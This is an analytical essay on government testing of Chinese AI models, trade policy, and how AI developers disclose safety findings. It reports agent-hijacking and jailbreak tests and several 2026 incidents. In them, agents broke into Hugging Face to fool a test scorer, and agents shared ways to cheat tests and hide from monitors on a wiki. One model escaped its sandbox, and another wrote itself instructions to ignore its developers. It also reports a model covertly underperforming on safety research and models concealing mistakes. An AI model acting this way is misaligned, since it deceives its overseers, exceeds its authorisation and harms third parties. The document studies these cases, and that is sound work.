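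CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent is working on. For example, an email might tell an AI assistant to send the attacker a password. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions. This is a serious weakness for any company that lets a model read its email. Lutnick drew a broader conclusion, saying in NIST's announcement that the report made it clear that "American AI dominates".

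The later reports cover stronger models.

| Model and developer | Published | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, R1 and R1-0528 | September 2025 | Behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | Best Chinese model so far, but behind leading US models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Spring 2026 | About eight months behind, but cheaper than similar models |
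| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026, with UK AISI | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but well behind the best US models |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | September 2026 | Most capable open-weight model at hacking |

To estimate how far behind a model is, CAISI combines results from many benchmarks using item response theory, a method also used to score school exams. It estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves half of the tasks of a given difficulty, the stronger one should solve about 91%.

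The Kimi K3 test drew on less data because the testers worked before Moonshot released the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited them to a few evaluations. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) estimates overall hacking ability from the 41 tasks of ExploitBench alone. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most severe outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

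The two institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-defended company.

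Other testers have reached similar conclusions, which would be hard to explain by the Commerce Department's interests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超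 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### How the choice of comparison changes the result

CAISI's measurements can be right and still give a misleading picture, depending on which models it compares. Its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, stressed that it was behind leading US models at hacking and software engineering. But the report's table also includes gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and K2 Thinking beat that on seven of the eight benchmarks. A company that wants to run a model on its own computers can't choose GPT-5, so for that company K2 Thinking was the stronger model.

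The choice of benchmark matters as much. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics competition) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
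| PortBench (translating programs, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench (attacks on known flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 is level with the American models on the first two benchmarks and far behind on the last two. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. No developer could have trained on PortBench's tasks, which is a good reason to give it extra weight, but outsiders can't repeat the test because the tasks are private.

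The same disagreement arose over DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model roughly matched the best American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported and did worse on some that CAISI added. A critic could suspect CAISI of picking tests that the model would fail. CAISI said it had committed to the full set of benchmarks before it saw the results. A drug trial's protocol provides the same safeguard, but CAISI did not register its plan publicly, so readers have to take its word.

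Differences in safeguards can mislead readers more subtly. CAISI measured what the American models could do using versions without their outer layer of safeguards, such as filters, but tested how well they resisted misuse with those filters on. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights both times, without any filters that Z.ai adds to its own online service. Each choice makes sense, because filters would hide part of a model's ability and an attacker who downloads GLM-5.2 can ignore Z.ai's filters. But a reader who combines the two results may imagine an American model with both the full hacking score and the full protection, which the public can't buy. CAISI explains the settings in an appendix.

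Cost comparisons are also open to interpretation. In 2025 CAISI reported that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results. Comparing the cost of the same results is more useful than comparing list prices, since a model with a low list price may need more text to finish a task. But this method requires an American model of about the same ability, and it is a poor guide to the costs of a company that runs the weights itself. When CAISI compared models of similar ability in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper.

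The early reports also covered things that have little to do with safety, such as adoption. CAISI noted that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and that Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1. Adoption affects how many people a flaw could harm, but it doesn't make the model itself less safe.

CAISI also measured political content, by how often a model's answers agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. This matters to someone who asks the model about Chinese politics, but hardly at all to someone who uses it to repair software. The test measures only one government's influence, so it can't show whether American models have a political slant of their own. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on adoption or political content,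 which makes it a better safety report than the first one.

In October 2025, Eric Hartford, a programmer who makes modified versions of open models, called the DeepSeek report a political hit piece and correctly noted that it contained no evidence of backdoors or stolen data. But the report's most serious findings were about hijacking and jailbreaks, and a model can be vulnerable to both without a backdoor.

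CAISI has also published results that favor GLM-5.2, which a propagandist would have left out. Public hijacking attacks never succeeded against the model, and it held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that CAISI's software tailored to it, though not as long as the American models. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack without saying why. CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics. Without that prompt, the model's scores would have been 5 to 10% lower.

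### Publication stops, then resumes for Chinese models

On 9 June 2026, three days before the Fable 5 order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while the government carried out President Trump's executive order of 2 June. Under that order, the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency were to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking ability.

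On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, called on CAISI to resume publishing its research. In his letter, in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argues that published results help researchers and companies build on each other's work. He also praises CAISI for showing how Chinese models compare with "U.S. offerings" and for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". Although Budd wanted more openness, he valued the reports partly as a way to help American companies compete.

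CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, nine days after finishing it, and the Kimi K3 results on 23 July. Nothing public shows whether Budd's letter made a difference. The GLM-5.3 assessment followed in September. In early December, NIST's list of CAISI news included all three assessments but no evaluation of an American model since the halt. The list leaves out Kimi K2 Thinking, so it isn't complete, but a public report on a leading American model would probably have attracted attention.

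The centre used to publish such reports. In late 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published the results of joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It still tests American models, and its reports on Chinese models compare the two and find that the Chinese models fall short.

Part of this has an innocent explanation. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without permission. To test an unreleased American model, CAISI needs the developer's voluntary cooperation, which the developer might withdraw if CAISI published embarrassing results. Coordinated disclosure would also justify waiting to publish until the developer had fixed any weakness. But neither reason would prevent CAISI from publishing a short report afterwards.

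One-sided publication brings back the problem in Dye's model, because outsiders can't tell whether silence about an American model means that CAISI found nothing wrong. Foreign buyers may then also distrust even accurate reports on Chinese models. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's openness to outside interests already undermines trust in its oversight of AI. UK AISI's participation makes the Kimi K3 test easier to trust, because Britain has less to gain than the United States from Moonshot's failure.

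### Z.ai warns about its own model

Z.ai had published no hacking, hijacking or safeguard results for GLM-5.2, but it disclosed more about its next model, GLM-5.3. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the model's scores on ExploitBench and CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, and arranged for selected security partners to examine the model before it released the weights.

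Z.ai had reason to be nervous about such an announcement because it was already on the Entity List and American politicians were investigating the use of Chinese models. The theory of disclosure may explain why it made the announcement anyway. Once the weights were public, any government or competitor could measure the model's hacking ability within days, so Z.ai had little to gain from hiding it, and a warning made the company look more responsible.

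The warning was also good advertising for Z.ai. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and presents it among the model's strengths, next to coding. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January, and by July its market value had risen roughly tenfold to $65 billion. Investors may well have read the warning as evidence that Z.ai was catching up with American AI companies.

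The two-week delay gave defenders some time but did not produce strong safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, and they chose both the attacks and the comparison. Still, anyone with the weights can repeat their tests on GLM-5.3, and CAISI had already seen the previous version help with attack development. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that the model's abilities can help defenders.

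Within three days of Z.ai's disclosure, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI sells closed alternatives and was about to launch GPT-6 Astra. The disclosure gave Z.ai's competitors an argument against the company, but they would have had the same argument from their own tests a few weeks later.

### From test results to bans

Several governments restricted DeepSeek long before CAISI tested it. In early 2025, Italy blocked its app over privacy, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices. US Representative Darin LaHood introduced a bill that February to ban it from federal devices. When CAISI's report came out in September, he told Axios he hoped it would win more support for the bill.

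The US defence authorisation law of December 2025 required the Pentagon to bar AI made by DeepSeek and certain other Chinese developers from its systems. Z.ai is on the Entity List, but that doesn't stop Americans from downloading its models.

A report that two House committees released on 20 November 2026 would go much further. The committees spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese open-weight models, using Airbnb, DoorDash and the programming company Anysphere as examples. The report's 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, and a systematic programme to evaluate them, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The committees can't impose these proposals by themselves.

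The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party combine safety and commercial concerns in their five findings. One finding is that the United States has no open-weight alternative "at the price and performance the market demands". In another, the committees accuse Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models, and in a third they describe a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI. These three findings may be good reasons for a trade policy, but they don't depend on the results of safety tests.

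The committees' safety evidence also supports a different policy from the ban they recommend on Chinese models in federal contracts. They cite NIST's and Anthropic's findings on GLM-5.3's hacking ability, and a series of break-ins at South Korean banks by an attacker who reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. But the ban would not stop a criminal from downloading a Chinese model. It would protect against a separate danger, that a model might act against the company using it by obeying a hijacker or a hidden instruction. The public evidence on that danger is weaker, and GLM-5.2's results on hijacking were better than DeepSeek's a year earlier.

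The committees reply that a Chinese model can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is possible, since nobody can yet inspect a model's parameters and rule out hidden behaviour. But by this reasoning a Chinese developer could never clear its model by doing well on a test, so it has as little to gain from openness as Huawei had in the end. If the developer's nationality is the reason for the ban, the government should say so and not present the ban as the result of an evaluation.

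Remler (2026) argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. The title suggests that testing would come before any restriction, which would at least give developers a reason to fix what the testers found.

When governments began to ban DeepSeek in February 2025, China's foreign ministry accused them of stretching national security and politicising trade. Z.ai said in January 2025 that its Entity List designation had no factual basis. China's treatment of Micron and Nvidia weakens the government's complaint, because its regulator published far less evidence against them than CAISI has against DeepSeek. The House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models, which would partly achieve what the American restrictions are meant to do.

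### When is a safety rule a trade barrier?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules offer a test for telling a real safety rule from protection for domestic companies. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers mandatory rules about a product's characteristics. Article 2.1 forbids governments from treating imports worse than similar domestic products. Under Article 2.2, a rule must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as human safety or national security, given the risks of not achieving it. Governments should also base their rules on international standards where suitable ones exist.

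For example, in 2009 the United States banned most flavoured cigarettes because they attract young smokers. The ban covered clove cigarettes, which came mainly from Indonesia, but exempted menthol, which American companies made. In 2012 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that protecting the young was a legitimate aim. They still ruled against the United States because menthol attracts young smokers in the same way, so the health risk, though real, did not explain why the law treated the two products differently.

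By that reasoning, a government that banned Chinese open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards would find the ban hard to defend if American open-weight models stayed on sale, since users can remove their safeguards too. It could defend a ban more easily by pointing to a risk that only the Chinese models have, such as a developer having to obey Chinese intelligence agencies, and by showing that a milder measure would not be enough.

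In practice, the WTO may have little say. The agreement applies to goods, and members have never settled whether downloaded software is a good or a service. The agreement also excludes a government's rules for its own purchases, so it would not cover a ban in federal contracts. A separate WTO agreement covers government purchasing, but China has not joined it. The United States also maintains that each country alone can judge what its security requires. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments.

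The United States makes the opposite complaint about Europe. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. That April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the European Commission opposing its draft code of practice for general-purpose AI. In a joint trade statement in August, the two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", while the EU said its right to regulate was not up for negotiation.

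The EU's AI Act places extra duties, including evaluations, on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Much of the burden falls on American companies, but the same threshold applies to French and Chinese developers, and the amount of computing is at least roughly related to what a model can do. The US therefore has a weaker case under the ban on discrimination than under Article 2.2 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, where it could argue that a lighter rule would work as well.

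A US rule could meet the same standard by setting a limit on hacking ability for every model whose safeguards users can remove. GLM-5.3 might well exceed that limit. The American open-weight model that the House committees want the country to build might exceed it too, once it was good enough to replace GLM-5.3.

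## What do AI developers report, and what do they leave out?

A limit on AI models' hacking ability would need honest figures for every model. Anyone can test an open-weight model, but governments and customers learn about a closed model mainly from what its developer publishes. In 2025 and 2026, developers left out, delayed or softened some findings. They have also published findings that made their own products look worse.

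### Testing with and without safeguards

A developer can test a model with or without its safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that either result alone can mislead. A model that refuses every dangerous request is still dangerous if attackers can get past the refusals, and a model that tries to answer every such request may be fairly harmless if it knows too little to help.

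Bowen and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group FAR.AI, surveyed what companies had published by early 2025. Of the companies they covered, only OpenAI had reported detailed results both with and without safeguards, for its model o1. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its models for knowledge useful in making weapons, but it did not define "low" and gave no results with safeguards on. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on, although customers could remove the model's refusals by retraining it on their own data. Meta summarized its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, and DeepSeek's document for V3 contained no safety evaluation.

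An experiment in the same paper shows why one score isn't enough to judge a model's risk. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry with multiple-choice questions mild enough that the models almost never refused. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70 and 75%. The researchers then had the questions rewritten as open requests and kept the 39 that a filter rated unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these and o1 with 10 to 15%. Someone who saw only the knowledge scores would have thought the two models equally risky. The sample is small and the models are long out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figures.

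The largest American developers now report much more of this, at least for hacking. OpenAI published both kinds of result for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic disclosed that UK AISI quickly jailbroke Fable 5. One likely reason is that their models became too capable to call harmless. Once a company concedes that a model is dangerous, its case for selling the model rests on the safeguards, so it has to publish something about them. Developers elsewhere report less consistently, as Z.ai's silence about GLM-5.2 showed.

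### When a report doesn't explain its conclusion

A company can publish many test scores without explaining why they show that a model is safe. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) found this in reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. For example, OpenAI gave its model o3 four biology tests. o3 did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that o3 was close to but below its danger threshold, without saying what score would have crossed it. DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous weapons-related capabilities, and published results from six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison.

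Stein-Perlman also argues that companies get low scores by testing weakly. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Anthropic scored its model Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks. METR had earlier scored the same model at 0.51 on those tasks, although Anthropic warned that the two figures were not directly comparable. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score with several attempts allowed.

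Stein-Perlman acknowledges that he picked these examples because they looked bad, so they can't show how common weak testing is. They also don't show why the testing was weak. A developer gains from a low score on a danger test, but a rushed team with no wish to hide anything would get the same score. DeepMind corrected its own figure upwards, which a company trying to hide a danger would be unlikely to do. Meta's model turned out not to be dangerous even when tested properly.

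OpenAI avoided this criticism with Astra by declaring that the model had reached the top level of the company's scale for hacking, so OpenAI didn't have to explain why the model's scores would rule out that danger. The criticism still applies wherever a company reports that a model has stayed below a threshold.

System cards have another gap, because companies write them for models they release but often use their most capable models internally first. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that there is no standard way to report on this internal use. Besides worrying about trade secrets and security, a developer may fear for its reputation, because admitting that its models work for long periods with little human supervision could attract regulators. Charnock and colleagues think developers could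 solve most of these problems by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or auditors in confidence. They concede that the worry about reputation would remain, since a regulator might dislike the details.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents taking a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It was the best-known AI incident of the year, and an internal model that OpenAI never intended to sell carried out most of it. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

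| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to a hacking evaluation and advise that there is no need to stop it |
| 5 July | After a server fails, staff discover that agents had taken control of it |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
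| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | Another alarm goes off at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI published within about a day of learning that its agents were responsible. It could hardly have kept this secret for long, because Hugging Face's own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. For most of the eight weeks between the first warning and the announcement, OpenAI didn't recognize how serious the activity was, and it admits that some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner. The delay was a failure of detection and isn't evidence of concealment. Still, a company has less reason to pay for good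 monitoring if it expects only trouble from such discoveries, just as a country has less reason to pay for laboratories if it fears a trade ban.

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July was also incomplete. It said the agents were looking for the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, later found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks properly. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). This finding makes the agents look more deceptive than OpenAI's first account did, but nothing suggests that OpenAI knew it in July. A company that reports within a day will get some things wrong. OpenAI corrected and extended the post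 a week later, disclosing that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the agents' behaviour but limited their study to 7–13 July. That excluded a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, in which agents gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The reviewers also had only a few days in OpenAI's offices. Still, Redwood Research reports that OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. When the reviewers pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied a fuller set in mid-August, according to METR (2026). The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 had joined the attack under review. OpenAI's own report left out the instructions it had given the agents,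 which outsiders would need to judge how far the test itself encouraged the behaviour.

### The wiki incident and the police tip

OpenAI was much slower to report the "wiki incident". For about two months in the first half of 2026, its agents used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki about programming, as a message board. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits in which agents shared ways to cheat on tests, hack, and hide from human monitors. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that when the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others.

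The public learned of the wiki incident in early September from the researchers and Reuters. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September but has not said when it found out. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). The company may have known even before the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz (2026) infers this in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* because the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the wiki.

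Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which doesn't fully answer an accusation about executives. It mainly argued that the industry has no standard for reporting this kind of misbehaviour. It had treated the wiki case as a research finding rather than a security incident, according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026). That view has some merit, because the agents broke into nothing and anyone could edit the wiki. But OpenAI was publishing detailed accounts of a very similar message board at the time, so its staff could see why the earlier one mattered.

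OpenAI also stayed silent about the wiki through the launch of Astra in the first days of September. That timing fits a commercial explanation, as does the contrast with the Hugging Face incident, which was almost certain to be discovered and which OpenAI reported within a day. But Hugging Face was a victim that needed to know at once, while the harm to the wiki was small and already over. OpenAI was also in the middle of its worst security crisis, and would have been reluctant to announce another embarrassment even if it had no product to launch.

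On 16 September OpenAI published a procedure for reporting misbehaviour, together with six more incidents. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the company promises to report simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, mostly those that involve other organisations, will take longer. These include the cases that outsiders most need to hear about, although there can be good reasons to wait, for example until another company has fixed a flaw. OpenAI decides which category each case belongs in, but employees can appeal to senior management against a decision not to publish.

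OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six cases as behaviour observed in the previous six months. Fried and Sabin date the earliest case to October 2025, 11 months before publication. Both accounts may be right if OpenAI noticed some of the behaviour long after it happened.

Anthropic also disclosed an incident late. In July 2026 its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam. Anthropic made this public on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The two months include the time Anthropic took to notice the tip, so they don't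 show that the company withheld the news. But by 30 July Anthropic had publicly reported that its models had broken into real systems during evaluations, so it had reason to search its other tests quickly.

The three cases look different when the time to detect and the time to disclose are separate.

| Incident | When the company knew | When the public knew | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|
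| Hugging Face breach, 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, and 21 July for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face |
| Wiki incident, until about June | Disputed, but weeks before September | Early September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| False police tip, July | Within about two months | 9 October | Anthropic |

Only the wiki incident involves good evidence that a company knew and chose to stay silent.

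### A risk report that understated the risk

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI may speed up AI development. A METR review published in November 2026 concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated this acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the difference.

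Readers can't check that estimate properly because Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. This is a recognised danger, and Ding's model of safety warnings and rivals, described earlier, favours a confidential channel for the same reason. But secrecy about faster research methods also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each consideration influenced the decision. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing such figures in less revealing summaries, as Anthropic did previously when it disclosed that staff felt on average four times as productive with its model Mythos Preview.

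Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had reached the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either basis, so the admission still counts. But with this wording, Anthropic can accept METR's conclusion about the threshold without accepting that its own August report had missed something.

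The understatement has no obvious commercial motive. Reaching the threshold brings obligations, which gives a company a reason to report slower progress, but investors like to hear that a company is speeding up. The August report may have been too cautious about a quantity that nobody measures well. Without METR's access, the public would have had only Anthropic's account. METR could not publish the best evidence, but it could tell readers that the evidence existed and pointed to faster progress.

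### "Fear-based marketing"

A company can also profit from reporting a danger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would not sell the model generally because of its hacking ability. It still published detailed test results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "fear-based marketing".

If Altman meant that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, later events are evidence against his claim. In July, Mythos Preview and one researcher found the attack on the proposed signature scheme HAWK, and HAWK's designers then withdrew it. In August, Altman's company issued a similar warning about Astra.

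Altman's case was stronger if he meant only that the warning was good for business. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell suggests to investors and large customers that the company is ahead, and within two months Anthropic filed confidentially to list its shares. But the warning also hurt Anthropic. The company gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, and officials later used the model as a standard of comparison when they shut down Fable 5. As a competitor, Altman also had a reason to play the warning down.

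A true warning about a dangerous capability can therefore be both sincere and profitable, so it is weak evidence that a company is candid in general. Reports that a model deceives its users or evades its monitors are better evidence, because few customers would pay more for a model that does either.

### Bad news that companies published anyway

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI published a report of this kind, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had noticed that OpenAI's model Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when they asked it to help with safety research. OpenAI then gave Astra matched programming tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the stated purpose was safety research and about 16% when it was making AI more capable. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

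The gap grew during training. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, but the gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI accepts that for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, the model would arguably have been right to refuse openly. Instead, Astra held back covertly, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The finding is damaging for a company that introduced Astra as the world's most aligned model. It also casts doubt on other evaluations, because a model that can covertly underperform might do so on a test of its dangerous capabilities. The report came two months after the launch, too late to influence the first buyers, although an effect like this may take months to find and measure.

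OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI could have released it and described these results mildly in a system card, but instead gave up the sales, at least until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

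Some incidents OpenAI disclosed in September were equally unflattering. During training, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal their mistakes and invented missing historical data. OpenAI also found 27 examples of an unreleased model from the Astra family writing itself instructions to ignore messages from its developers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that in July, the day before OpenAI took responsibility for that breach, it described another internal model that had escaped its restrictions and posted publicly on GitHub. OpenAI wrote that the model had spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, whereas earlier models had given up.

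### Why publish?

Developers disclose some problems partly because they expect others to find them. Posts on GitHub are public, and customers can test a model once it is on sale. Employees talk to journalists, as OpenAI learned from the wiki incident, and outside researchers were looking for traces of its agents. On 9 September these researchers reported that the agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). OpenAI published its six incidents a week later, when it had good reason to think that someone else might publish them first.

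This explanation fits the study of covert underperformance less well. Outsiders could have run similar tests on Astra, but they would have had to suspect the effect and build matched tasks to measure it.

Reputation may matter more there. A company that reports its own failures is more believable when it reports success, and may find it easier to hire researchers who care about safety. It can also influence future rules. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios he hoped the disclosures would help "inform shared standards and regulations". Fortune (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face breach, security researchers and executives across the industry were pressing OpenAI to publish what it had learned. Some of the people who decide what to disclose presumably also believe that others need to know.

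Companies may not benefit from reporting, though. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that while reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. They also argue that US state laws may not have required OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face breach.

Legal liability can encourage or discourage honest reporting. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, a company that sells shares to the public must publish a registration statement. Investors can sue if the statement is false or omits a material fact that it should have included, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Hiding a serious finding before its share sale could therefore cost Anthropic far more afterwards, which may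 be why the company announced in its securities filing that it had reached the threshold. But a false tip that the police marked as spam is probably not material, and neither are most individual test results. Outside a share sale, an honest report can increase a company's liability, because anyone harmed by its agents can use the report as evidence.

### Findings that leave no trace

AI developers have published some bad results against their own interest, but nobody can calculate what share they publish because there is no complete file like the FDA's. The incidents that became public are also an unusual sample, because in most of them agents left traces on other people's computers, where someone could find them. A poor result on a private test leaves no such trace, and if a company never published it, the public record would not show that it was missing.

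For the same reason, the delays can't show how much commercial stakes matter. The companies gave security reasons for some of their silence, and slow detection and embarrassment account for more of it. All three would also have affected a laboratory with nothing to sell.

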